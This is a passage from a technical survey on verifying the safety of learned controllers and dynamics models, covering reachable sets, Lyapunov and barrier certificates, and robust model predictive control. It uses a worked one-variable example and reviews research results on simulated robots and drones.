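x′ = 1.1 ReLU(x) − 1.1 ReLU(−x) + u

which equals 1.1x + u exactly. If the tool bounds this network and the policy network separately, the same kind of lines adds an allowance of 0.55 for the model. The radius after one step becomes 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.55 + 0.1 = 1.55, and the proof fails, although nothing about the plant or the policy has changed. Splitting at zero solves the problem here. With twelve state variables, splitting each one once produces 4,096 pieces, and later steps may need more splits.

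*Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) avoids such bounds by running Hamilton-Jacobi analysis directly on a learned network model. Gupta and Hwang use held-out transitions to estimate a range for the model's error in each state variable, and let an adversary choose the error within that range. A forward reachable tube from the starting states shows whether the controller can hit an obstacle. If it can, a backward reachable tube from each obstacle shows which starting states are at risk.

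Gupta and Hwang tested a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone, each controlled by a neural network trained with a penalty for collisions. The forward tubes overlapped an obstacle in both cases, and repeating the ground robot calculation with the true dynamics gave the same result. In both tasks, the backward tubes showed that some of the starting states could lead to a collision with one obstacle, but none could with the other. Randomly sampled runs agreed, except that the tubes were somewhat conservative. The analysis uses the learned model and its estimated error range, so it applies to the plant only if that range is wide enough everywhere to cover the model's actual error. Gupta and Hwang consider the computation required by the grid acceptable because others had used the same software with up to ten state variables.

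Another response is to learn a model that is easier to analyse. VELM, which Wang and Zhu present in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, searches for formulas built from arithmetic, sines and cosines that fit the recorded transitions. For the pole on its cart, it found that the new angle is the old angle plus 0.02 times the angular velocity. An engineer can recognise this as correct for steps of 0.02 seconds. The formulas for the velocities are longer, and some of their terms have no obvious physical meaning. Wang and Zhu chose formulas because reachability analysis of network models accumulates large errors over long horizons, whereas analysis of a formula with Taylor models can cover the whole task.

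VELM also replaces the policy during verification. It fits a separate linear rule to the network policy for each time step and adjusts these rules until it can prove them safe. The proof therefore applies to the linear rules acting on the learned formulas, with an error allowance equal to the largest error in the data. A safety filter then uses the result to restrict the network policy while it collects more data. In tests, VELM had far fewer safety violations during training than earlier methods and earned a similar reward. The filter gives no protection in the first round, when the learner has no model and a random policy gathers the data.

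### Training controllers and models that are easier to verify

Two controllers can perform equally well but differ greatly in how tightly a tool can bound their reachable states. Training usually ignores this difference, so engineers may find out only at the end that they cannot verify the result. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) describes an early alternative. The method uses a verifier to compute the current controller's reachable sets, measures how well they avoid the unsafe region and reach the goal, and adjusts the controller's parameters until the proof succeeds.

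Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik apply this idea to neural network controllers and neural network models in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024). Their training objective combines reward, safety in simulated runs and the bounds that α,β-CROWN computes over K steps. They raise K gradually because an untrained controller's bounds over many steps are too wide to be useful. They also keep a list of starting states that violated the safety limit or nearly did, because a change that helps at step 20 may invalidate the proof for step 5. If one controller cannot cover all the starting states, they keep it for those it can handle and train another for the rest.

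They tested lane following, a car avoiding obstacles, and three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. The proofs covered horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods, and in simulation the controllers stayed safe beyond those horizons. The method assumes that the network model matches the dynamics exactly. For a learned model, a verifier would have to add the error bound and check the controller again, and the reachable sets might then be too large to prove safety.

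Shen and Chou train both controllers and models for verification with a penalty based on the total width of the reachable sets. In tests with a drone and with a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, the penalty made the sets much smaller and reduced accuracy only slightly.

Penalizing wide sets affects the controller and the model differently. A controller keeps the sets small by steering the plant more firmly, whereas changing the model doesn't change the plant. If nearby states on the plant drift apart, the penalty could train the model to understate the drift, and the resulting proof would be too optimistic. Shen and Chou guard against this by comparing their sets with sampled runs of the true dynamics, which are available in these tests. They also state that guarantees computed with a learned model hold only for that model, and suggest adding a calibrated error bound. A verifier should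 measure that bound after training with the penalty is complete.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining a controller after a failed proof may fix the fault but create another elsewhere. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, instead changes the controller only where the failed proof shows a need. It works on controllers that divide the state space into small cells and take one fixed action in each. These controllers are trained by gradient descent, as neural networks are, but the result is a digital circuit. The analysis can find the actions for a set of states by looking up the cells that the set touches, so the policy adds no approximation error.

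Changing the last action before a violation is often too late. For example, a car closing on the vehicle ahead may already be going too fast for braking to help. ReachECO therefore searches backwards. It first looks for a different action in the cell where the violation occurs. If none works, it goes back one step at a time, looking for an action after which a safe continuation exists. Repairs for different violations may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original policy. The tool then recomputes the reachable sets from the first step the repair affects.

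On adaptive cruise control, the task that Fulton and Platzer also used, ReachECO repaired all five controllers. Given only the condition that a collision is unsafe, it took about 19 seconds per controller. In every case the reachable sets stopped growing, which proves safety for all time. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. A competing method fine-tuned controllers for the same kind of task for 200,000 more steps, but none was safe in all test runs.

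The other two tasks draw on the neural network category of ARCH-COMP, a competition that compares verification tools on shared problems. In a docking task, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. In a car task, the original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible one after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough for a safety proof and took 42 seconds.

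Simulated runs almost never visited some of those 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the repair removed a rare danger or a false alarm caused by over-approximation. A verifier could search for a run that breaks the requirement, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, but failing to find one would not prove that the alarm was false. The uncertainty may not matter much here, since the repaired controller has a proof and the change was small. But if every change to a plant's controller required new approval, engineers would want to know whether the danger was real.

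All three proofs are for systems with known differential equations and few state variables. They also depend on bounds for the motion between control steps. Kresse and colleagues derived these bounds separately for each task, initially with help from generative AI, and then reviewed them themselves. An error in a bound would invalidate that task's proof, so anyone relying on a proof should check its bounds independently.

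## Proving safety with a Lyapunov or barrier function

Over a long run, the sets computed in reachability analysis can grow until they are too large to prove anything. A certificate, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function, avoids this growth. It assigns a number to each state, and its conditions concern only a single step but imply a conclusion about all later steps. The verifier checks the conditions once, for every state in a region. Finding a function that meets them is the hard part.

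### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and supermartingales

A Lyapunov function V proves that the closed loop settles at its set point. V must be zero at the set point and positive everywhere else in the region, and it must fall at every step, so that V(x′) < V(x), where x′ is the state that follows x in the closed loop. If V falls throughout the set of states where V ≤ c, a plant that starts in that set stays in it and converges to the set point. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction, which contains every starting state from which the plant converges. For a safety claim, the verifier also checks that the set contains no unsafe states.

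A barrier function B can prove safety even if the plant does not converge. It must be at most zero on the permitted starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and no step may lead from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. For the one-variable plant, B = |x| − 1 is zero at the safety limit. With the policy u = −0.2x and the heaviest load, x′ = 1.2x − 0.2x = x, so the plant stays where it is. The barrier function proves that the plant never crosses the limit, but no Lyapunov function can exist because x does not converge to zero.

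For a random plant, the equivalent of a barrier function is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Suppose V is a nonnegative supermartingale that is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 on every unsafe state. If we stop each run as soon as it enters an unsafe state, the average of V over all runs stays at most 1. If a fraction p of the runs have stopped on unsafe states, they alone contribute at least 100p to that average. So 100p ≤ 1, and the probability of failure is at most 1 percent however long the plant runs.

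The gentle policy u = −0.15x fails under a constant heavy load but has such a certificate if the load varies. Let a be 1.0 or 1.2 with equal probability at each step, independently of earlier steps. Each step then multiplies x by 0.85 or 1.05. With V = 100x², the expected multiplier of V is (0.85² + 1.05²)/2 = 0.9125, so V falls on average. If |x| starts at 0.1 or less, V starts at 1 or less. V exceeds 100 outside the safety limit, so the plant fails with probability at most 1 percent.

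The proof of *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) gives a tighter bound of γᴺ/λ, where λ is the level of V on unsafe states, γ can be the factor by which V falls on average, and N can be the smallest number of steps in which the plant could become unsafe. The plant above needs at least 48 heavy loads in a row to get from 0.1 past the limit, so the bound drops to 0.9125⁴⁸/100, or about 0.012 percent. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) also requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount on average until the plant reaches a target. If V is at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states, the plant has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without becoming unsafe.

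These figures depend on the probabilities in the model. If heavy loads tend to persist for hours, 48 in a row may be routine, and the calculation above does not apply to that plant.

### A correct proof about the wrong plant

Now return to the firmer policy u = −0.4x, with the learned model 1.1x + u and an error of at most 0.1. Taking V = |x| gives

|x′| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.1

The right-hand side is below |x| whenever |x| is above 1/3. So V falls at every step outside the interval |x| ≤ 1/3, and a plant inside the interval stays there. This single inequality covers all time without propagating sets. The constant error allowance rules out a proof of convergence to zero, as it did with the reachable sets.

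Suppose the true coefficient is a = 1.5. The closed loop is then x′ = 1.1x, so the state moves away from the set point unless it starts at zero. The proof about the model is still correct, but the model's actual error is 0.4|x|, which exceeds the assumed bound of 0.1 only when |x| is above 0.25. A tester who recorded the plant only during quiet operation near the set point would therefore find every measurement within the bound.

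### Training a certificate by searching for counterexamples

A suitable V is hard to guess for a plant with many variables, so engineers usually train a neural network to serve as V. They train it on sample states, often together with the policy, and then search for a state where the conditions fail. They add that counterexample to the training data and repeat. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a sound verifier checks the whole region.

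Suppose the policy for the one-variable plant is u = −kx, where k is adjustable and starts at the gentle policy's value of 0.15, and V is fixed as |x|. A search over all permitted states and loads finds a counterexample at x = 1 and a = 1.2, where the next state is 1.05 and V has therefore risen. Training on this counterexample increases k above 0.2, which brings 1.2 − k below 1. The next search finds no counterexample, and the verifier can confirm the result for every load.

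If the search had used only the learned model, with a = 1.1, it would have found no counterexample, and k would have stayed at 0.15. The Lyapunov condition depends on the transition model through V(x′), because x′ is the model's prediction of the plant's next state. In the code that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses for a Lyapunov proof, the user supplies the controller, the Lyapunov function and the dynamics as modules. The verifier does not check whether the dynamics module matches the plant.

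### A certificate for a learned model

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues include the model's uncertainty in the Lyapunov check. They start from a rough physical model and learn its errors with a Gaussian process. They assume that, with high probability, the true next state lies within βσ of the predicted state μ for all states and actions at once, where σ is the prediction's standard deviation. They also assume a deterministic plant, Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy, and an initial policy that already stabilises the plant in some small region. Their theory takes a Lyapunov function as given.

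The check runs on a grid of states, and each grid state must satisfy

V(μ) + L_V βσ < V(x) − Lτ

where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. The term L_V βσ is the most that the model's error can add to V. The term Lτ covers the states between grid points: τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid, and L limits how fast the change in V can vary.

Using a grid shrinks the region where the test can prove that V falls. On the one-variable plant with u = −0.4x, the formula for L gives 1.2 × (0.4 + 1) + 1 = 2.68. With βσ replaced by the error bound of 0.1 and 100 evenly spaced grid points (τ = 0.01), the test proves that V falls where |x| is above about 0.42, compared with 1/3 for the exact inequality. With 20 points, it proves this only above 0.78. States near the set point always fail such a test, and Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on the initial policy there.

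The certificate also lets the learner explore safely. The learner tries the action about which the model is most uncertain, choosing only from actions whose next state is sure to lie in the proven region, even with the largest permitted error. From there the current policy can bring the plant back. The new measurement reduces σ, more states pass the test, and the proven region can grow. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that exploration eventually covers everything that a learner with near-exact knowledge of the dynamics could declare safe from the same start. The proof assumes that the learner can reach any state in the proven region.

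A practical version of the method was tested on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The physical model given to the algorithm understated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each. After 50 data points, the region proven safe had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

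The experiment supports a weaker claim than the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because its theoretical value was very conservative, so the confidence applies to each state separately and not to the whole region at once. They also gave up the guarantee about exploration. The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables, and they suggest using finer cells only where the proof requires them.

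### System sizes and verification times

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replace the fixed grid with the network verifier α,β-CROWN. They build V to be zero at the set point and positive elsewhere whatever its weights are, so they only have to check that it decreases. To find counterexamples, they start from random states and move each one in the direction that most increases the violation. This search takes little enough compute to run throughout training, so they run the sound verifier only afterwards.

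Yang and colleagues also reduce what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box, then certified the largest set V ≤ c that fitted inside it. The new method requires V to fall only where it is below a chosen level, and requires the next state to stay in the box. In their example, each step shrinks both coordinates of the plant's state by 10 percent, and V is the squared distance from the origin. Every starting state in the square box is safe, but the earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside it, which covers 79 percent of the square. The new method certifies the whole square.

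Some learned controllers do not receive the full state. One steers a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane using six laser distance measurements. A second network estimates the state, and the verifier treats the estimation errors as additional state variables, for a total of eight.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) work in continuous time, where the verifier must bound V's rate of change. This rate is a product of V's slope and the plant's velocity, and products are hard to bound with linear functions.

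| Work | System | State variables | What the verifier proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Convergence from a region | 33 s |
| | Vehicle following a path | 2 | Convergence from a region | 39 s |
| | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Convergence from a region | 1.1 h |
| | Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4, including estimation errors | Convergence from a region | 94 s |
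| | Planar quadrotor, laser sensor | 8, including estimation errors | Convergence from a region | 8.9 h |
| Li and colleagues | Four small systems | 2 | Convergence to a small set | 3 to 4 s |
| | Pole on a cart | 4 | Convergence to a small set | 21 h |
| | Planar quadrotor | 6 | The plant never leaves one set | 58 h |
| | Full quadrotor | 12 | Nothing | n/a |

dReal, a general-purpose solver used in earlier work, took between about two minutes and eleven hours on the two-variable systems. The newer tool is much faster, but the times still rise steeply with the number of variables. The two groups' times are not directly comparable because their systems and certified regions differ.

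Li and colleagues mainly improved the size of the regions, which were 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods. For the largest gains, however, they could only search for counterexamples. On the pole and cart, the final region fills less than 1 percent of the box of training states, so almost all random samples fall outside it. They use a theorem by Zubov that describes a function whose value reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. Training V to resemble that function shows roughly where the edge is, and they draw samples from both sides of it.

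Their experiments also show that simulation can fall far short of a proof. After the first stage of training, every sampled run of the pole and cart converged, yet in every trial a search found states where V did not decrease. This V is therefore not yet a valid certificate, but the controller may still be sound, because a different V might work for it. For the full quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs converged. This is good statistical evidence, but long searches often still found counterexamples, and the controller was not certified.

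Implementation mistakes can also invalidate a proof. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verifier had skipped part of the region for a six-variable aircraft model, and the corrected version failed to prove the property. According to Li and colleagues, two earlier continuous-time methods trained policies that did not hold the plant still at its set point, so their convergence guarantees were unsound. A reviewer can check the code for both errors without repeating the proof.

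All the proofs in the table assume the equations of motion are exact. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows a disturbance whose permitted size depends on the state. A bound on a learned model's error can have the same form, such as 0.1|x| for the one-variable plant. The method worked on six simulated systems, and it speeds up the verifier by using bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives. The computation it needs also grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and the paper describes very large systems as a fundamental challenge.

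### Using a value function as the certificate

A model-free learner often produces a value function, which can serve as a candidate Lyapunov function without anyone having to design one. Suppose the learner minimises a cost r that is positive everywhere except at the set point. Without discounting, the value of a state is the cost of this step plus the value of the next state, so v(x′) = v(x) − r. The value therefore falls at every step until the system reaches the set point, as a Lyapunov function must. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this argument to obtain the candidate for their pendulum.

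Discounting weakens the argument. The relation becomes v(x) = r + γv(x′), so

v(x′) = (v(x) − r) / γ

and the value falls only if r is larger than (1 − γ)v(x). With γ = 0.95, a state with value 10 and a cost of 0.4 leads to a state with value 9.6/0.95 ≈ 10.1, so v has risen. This can happen even when the plant is on its way to the set point.

In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) add a trained correction to the value function to form V, and require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps be below its present value. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the sequence 10, 12, 7 passes even though V rises at first, because (0.4 × 12 + 1.6 × 7)/2 = 8, which is below 10.

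They first measure the benefit on the plant x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises this plant whenever γ is above 1/3, but a standard method of correcting the value function proves stability only for γ above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowers that threshold to 0.62, and longer averages bring it closer to 1/3. A verifier could check stability in such a simple case by computing the closed-loop multiplier directly, so the example is useful mainly for showing how conservative each method is.

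The weaker condition is useful for tasks such as swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor, where the controller must first swing away from the goal to build up speed. Long and colleagues trained certificates for existing PPO, SAC and TD-MPC policies on this task. They did the same for SAC and TD-MPC on swinging up a pole on a cart, where the PPO policy failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states. The method therefore applies to model-free controllers (PPO and SAC) and model-based ones (TD-MPC, the predecessor of the planner TD-MPC2). The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart.

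These are tests on sampled states. With no failures among 10,000 random states, up to about 0.03 percent of states could still violate the condition, at 95 percent confidence. Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs only for other controllers, trained together with their certificates on systems with known equations. For these controllers, averaging over three steps instead of one enlarged the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum, but only from 103 to 114 for a planar quadrotor. Verification also took longer because the tool had to bound every intermediate state.

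Because the weaker condition lets V rise temporarily, the plant can leave the certified set before returning to it. The formal check verifies that the intermediate states stay inside a fixed box, so it proves safety only if the whole box is safe.

A value function can also serve as a barrier function. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proves theorems that connect the two and proposes ways to measure how well a learned value function meets the conditions for a barrier function. If the only penalty is 1 on entering an unsafe state, and the discount factor is γ, a state from which the plant fails after k steps has value γᵏ and a state from which it never fails has value 0, so the safe states are exactly those with value 0. But with γ = 0.95, a state 100 steps from failure has a value of only 0.006, so a network with errors of 0.01 cannot distinguish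 it from a safe state.

Checking a learned certificate still requires a model. Training can produce the candidate V without one, but the condition compares V at x with V at later states, which a model has to supply. Long and colleagues got those states from a simulator when they tested existing policies, and from a set of equations in their proofs. Marzari and colleagues similarly say that learned certificates in general "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

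The checking step may need less than a full environment model, though, because a certificate for a fixed policy requires only the next state under that policy, not under every action. A tester could place the one-variable plant at 100 evenly spaced states, run the policy for one step from each, and measure how much |x| changes. A Lipschitz constant for the closed loop would extend the result to the states in between, but that constant is itself an assumption about the plant. The tester would also have to repeat the measurements under the heaviest and lightest loads, including at states next to the safety limit.

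## Verifying a controller that plans while it runs

To check a certificate or compute a reachable set, a verifier has to bound the policy's actions over a whole region of states. It can do this for a policy network because the network is a fixed sequence of sums and ReLUs. A controller that uses model predictive control (MPC) uses its model to search for a good plan at every step, so its action also depends on which plan the search returns.

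### When the search stops early

A very simple planner for the one-variable plant looks one step ahead. Using the model 1.1x + u, it looks for the action that minimises

(1.1x + u)² + 1.75u²

The first term penalises a predicted state far from the set point, and the second penalises effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −0.4x. If the planner always finds the exact minimum, every proof about the policy u = −0.4x also applies to the planner.

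Suppose instead that the controller uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.05, starts from u = 0, and has time for two iterations. Each iteration replaces u with 0.725u − 0.11x, so u is about −0.19x after the second. Under the heaviest load, each control step then multiplies x by 1.01, and the plant drifts past its limit. A third iteration would bring u to about −0.25x and the multiplier to 0.95, which is safe. The safety of this controller therefore depends on the number of iterations, which is not part of the model or the cost function.

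Many planners begin each search from the previous solution, which is called a warm start. *Suboptimal MPC with a Computation Governor* (2024) models an optimiser that stops after a set number of iterations and starts the next time step from its final values. The action then depends on the previous action as well as on x. Suppose the planner in the example runs one iteration per step under the heaviest load, starting from x = 1 with a previous action of 0. The state rises to 1.09, then to 1.11, before falling towards zero. The loop is stable, but the state breaks the safety limit before it settles. A proof must therefore treat the plant and optimiser as one system. *A Lyapunov Function for the Combined System-Optimizer Dynamics* (2020) uses this approach to prove stability for MPC that runs a limited number of iterations.

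The cost function in this example has a single minimum, but a robot approaching a pillar can have two, one for passing on each side. An optimiser that starts from a plan on the left will often stay there even if the right side is much shorter. Near the point where both routes have equal cost, a tiny change in a sensor reading can switch the plan from one side to the other. The action then jumps, which rules out arguments that rely on a Lipschitz constant.

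According to *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026), finding the global optimum of a nonlinear model predictive control (MPC) problem is impractical in real time. Engineers instead accept a local solution or replace the dynamics with a linear approximation around the current state. Existing stability analyses of nonlinear MPC typically assume a global optimum at every step or add other assumptions, so many of them don't cover the software that runs in practice.

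Planners from reinforcement learning often search by random sampling. The planner in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses settings from TD-MPC2. It plans three steps ahead and draws 512 samples in each of six rounds, using the best 64 to guide the next round. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the resulting policy is random, partly because the optimiser is random. The controller can therefore choose different actions in the same state, and a worst-case proof has to cover all of them. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't improve the plan.

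The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the model. Nath and colleagues kept a learned model fixed and replaced a gradient-based optimiser with a sampling method. On Reacher, a task in which a simulated two-joint arm moves to a target, the success rate fell from 83.5 to 57 percent.

The search may also find no plan that satisfies the constraints. The controller must still send some action, so the verifier needs the fallback code that chooses it. Many designs avoid this failure by using soft constraints, which permit violations but penalise them. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as hard constraints whenever the hard constraints can be met. When they can't be met, the optimiser returns a plan that breaks the safety limit, and the software may treat this as a normal result. A verifier should check that the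 software raises an alarm in this case.

### What a robust MPC proof needs

Robust MPC is the established way to allow for model error in a planner. Its proofs need a bound on the error, constraints tight enough to leave a margin for it, a safe set where every plan ends, and an argument that a valid plan will always exist. For the one-variable plant, the error bound is 0.1 per step while |x| ≤ 1.

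Constraint tightening keeps the predicted states far enough inside the limit that the plant stays safe even with the worst permitted error. If the plan is a fixed list of actions, the possible deviation follows e′ = 1.1e + 0.1, as it did for long forecasts. This is too pessimistic, because the controller will observe the plant and replan. A better calculation assumes that each later action includes a correction of −0.4 times the deviation from the plan, which gives e′ = 0.7e + 0.1.

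| Step | Largest deviation, fixed plan | Limit on predicted state, fixed plan | Largest deviation, with feedback | Limit on predicted state, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.331 | 0.669 | 0.219 | 0.781 |

Over eight steps, the deviation from a fixed plan can reach 1.14, which leaves no room for any plan. With feedback, the limit never falls below 2/3, however long the plan is. But the corrections use up some of the actuator's range. A deviation of 0.1 may need a correction of 0.04, so the second planned action must stay within 0.46 instead of 0.5, and the third within 0.432. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) chooses the feedback in advance to minimize the tightening, which enlarges the region of attraction.

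Schoellig and colleagues show the effect on a simulated car that crosses bumpy ground under a speed limit, with a Gaussian process as its terrain model. The controller broke the limit when the constraint was not tightened. A margin of two predicted standard deviations reduced the violations but worsened performance on the control objective. Adding data from ground the model had not covered then improved performance without violations. Two standard deviations are not a worst-case bound, so the result supports at most a probabilistic claim.

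Tightened constraints keep the plant safe only for the time the plan covers. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and plans one second ahead. A plan to hold that speed ends two metres before the wall and satisfies every constraint. Half a second later the wall is seven metres away. Even under full braking the car would cover 7.5 metres in the next second, so no valid plan is left and the car will crash.

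To prevent this, every plan must end in a terminal set, which is a set of states in which a simple backup controller can keep the plant safe forever despite the model's error. For the car, the set contains the combinations of speed and distance from which the car can still stop, and requiring plans to end there would have ruled out the first plan. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) uses a linear controller around the set point as the backup and bounds the model's error separately inside the terminal set. For the one-variable plant, the policy u = −0.4x can serve as the backup, and the limit of 0.781 on the last predicted state already defines a suitable terminal set.

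The last part of the proof is recursive feasibility: if the planner has a valid plan now, it will have one at the next step too, whatever permitted error occurs. Suppose the current plan meets the limits 0.9, 0.83 and 0.781. The plant takes one step and ends up at most 0.1 from the prediction. The controller can keep the rest of the old plan and add the feedback correction:

- The old second state becomes the new first one. The deviation adds at most 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the state is at most 0.83 + 0.07 = 0.9.
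- The old third state becomes the new second one, and is at most 0.781 + 0.049 = 0.83.
- The backup policy supplies the new third state, which is at most 0.7 × 0.83 = 0.581 and so within 0.781.

The action limits hold by the same reasoning, so one valid plan at the start guarantees a valid plan at every later step. A valid plan also keeps the plant safe, since the next state is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. *Once upon a time step* (2023) remarks that in earlier robust MPC methods, recursive feasibility already implies that the plant satisfies its constraints.

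The shifted old plan also limits the harm an unfinished search can do. It is available before the search starts, so the controller can use it whenever the optimiser runs out of time or returns a plan that breaks a tightened limit. *Towards parallelizable sampling-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2017) describes suboptimal MPC as starting from a valid plan and improving it step by step. For a safety claim, the verifier can then check the short routine that tests plans and leave the optimiser unverified. A claim that the plant converges needs a further condition, usually that each new plan scores no worse on the optimiser's objective than the shifted old one.

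All of this still depends on the error bound. If the plant's factor a were 1.5, the shifted plan might break its limits, and the planner might find no valid plan.

A planner can use a network as its model and still compute sound reachable sets around its plans. Shen and Chou built one that samples many candidate plans and scores each on its cost and the size of its reachable set. It is fast enough to run on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Their formulation requires safety up to the end of each plan and has no terminal set, so the car's problem could still arise.

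### Robust planning from camera images

Nath and colleagues apply robust MPC to a latent world model that receives only camera images. An encoder network compresses each image into 5 numbers for the Reacher arm and 12 for two other tasks. The latent state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. It is trained to predict five steps ahead from its own outputs, so training penalizes errors that build up over a plan.

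The conformal error bound is an ellipsoid around each prediction. Its shape varies with the state and action only in the Reacher task. The planner optimises a plan together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. It approximates the network as linear along the plan, computes how an error at each step would spread through later steps, and tightens the constraints by the total effect of these errors.

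Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent states and actions stay inside the computed sets for all T steps of the plan. It makes three assumptions:

- The errors in operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors.
- The ellipsoids along the plan contain the ones that belong to the states the controller actually visits.
- The feedback works for every permitted error in the linear approximation.

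The third assumption leaves out the difference between the network and its linear approximation. The first assumption, exchangeability, is the hardest to defend. Calibration, like training, used expert runs, which came from a SAC policy for Reacher and a scripted planner for one of the manipulation tasks. In operation, however, the robust planner chooses the actions. Nath and colleagues argue that the transitions are similar enough, but neither their argument nor the restriction to familiar latent states proves exchangeability.

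The guarantee also covers only T steps, which is 5 for Reacher and 10 for the other tasks, while runs in the training data last up to 100. The permitted risk was 0.1 for two tasks and 0.4 for the third. If this is the risk for a whole plan, which is the more favourable reading, the third task has a 60 percent guarantee over ten steps. The optimisation has no invariant terminal set, so the theorem does not carry over from one plan to the next. To save time, the planner also runs only one iteration of its main solver at each step, starting from a plan produced by random sampling.

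The safety property is also learned. In the cube task, a robot arm carries a cube and must keep its gripper below 9 centimetres. The planner has no measurement of height, so it uses a classifier trained on images labelled with the simulator's known rule. The classifier is a weighted sum of the 12 latent numbers plus a constant. The theorem does not include the risk that the classifier misses a violation, so a verifier has to add it. If the classifier labels some dangerous latent states as safe, the planner can choose actions that lead to them.

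The experiments covered three simulated tasks, each with 35 random combinations of start and goal. In the third task, two arms carry a rope over a bump. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the constraint.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planner | 100 | 94.29 | 100 |
| Same constraints, no error margins | 100 | 25.00 to 30.56 | 69.44 to 77.78 |
| Planner with a learned latent safety filter | 100 | 0 | 37.14 |
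| Planner with a penalty for leaving familiar safe states | 0 | 0 | 57.15 |
| No constraints | 0 | 0 | 54.29 |

The ranges in the second row cover versions with and without the restriction to familiar latent states. On the cube and rope tasks, the error margins had a much larger effect than that restriction, which is good evidence that tightening the constraints helps when the model is imperfect. On Reacher, the margins were unnecessary for safety. The comparison with the learned filter is less informative because the filter was probably a poor one. On the rope task, the filtered planner was safe in 13 of 35 runs, while the planner with no protection was safe in 19.

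The robust planner's caution also made it finish the task less often. It completed 31 of 35 rope runs, while the unconstrained planner reached the goal every time, though often by passing through the obstacle. Even with a perfect safety record over 35 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. (The percentages in the second row correspond to 36 runs instead of 35, which the paper does not explain.) Planning took 0.36 seconds per step on the cube task and 0.65 on the rope task, whereas each step in the training data lasts 0.05 seconds. A pair of real robot arms moved a rope using camera images, but with the basic planner and no safety constraints.

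### What a plan shows a reviewer

Unlike a plain policy network, a planner can record the future it predicts. If the model works in physical units, a reviewer can see how close the plan comes to a restricted zone and which constraint limits it. The reviewer can also compare each prediction with what the plant did one step later. Over weeks of operation, these comparisons build a record of the model's error under the actual controller, which is the kind of data conformal calibration needs.

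A recorded plan can still mislead a reviewer, because the controller carries out only the first action before planning again. For example, a delivery robot with a low battery might make plans that all end with a turn towards the charger. If turning one step later always scores slightly better, each new plan postpones the turn, and the robot never turns. Each plan looks sensible on its own, so the reviewer has to check the sequence of first actions that the controller takes when it runs in closed loop.

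Plans in a latent space also have to be translated into a form people can interpret. Nath and colleagues plot theirs in two dimensions, and some of the computed sets overlap the region that represents the obstacle. They plausibly attribute the overlap to information lost in the projection. But a projection that can create a false overlap could presumably also hide a real one, so such a plot is weak evidence of whether a plan avoids the obstacle.

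Predicted video is easier to read, and perhaps more persuasive than it should be. A believable video may not depend on the robot's actions at all, in which case the model that produced it does not meet Hou and colleagues' requirement for a world model. A reviewer can test for this by keeping the starting image the same, changing the planned action, and checking whether the predicted future changes as it should.

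### Exact rules and wrong values

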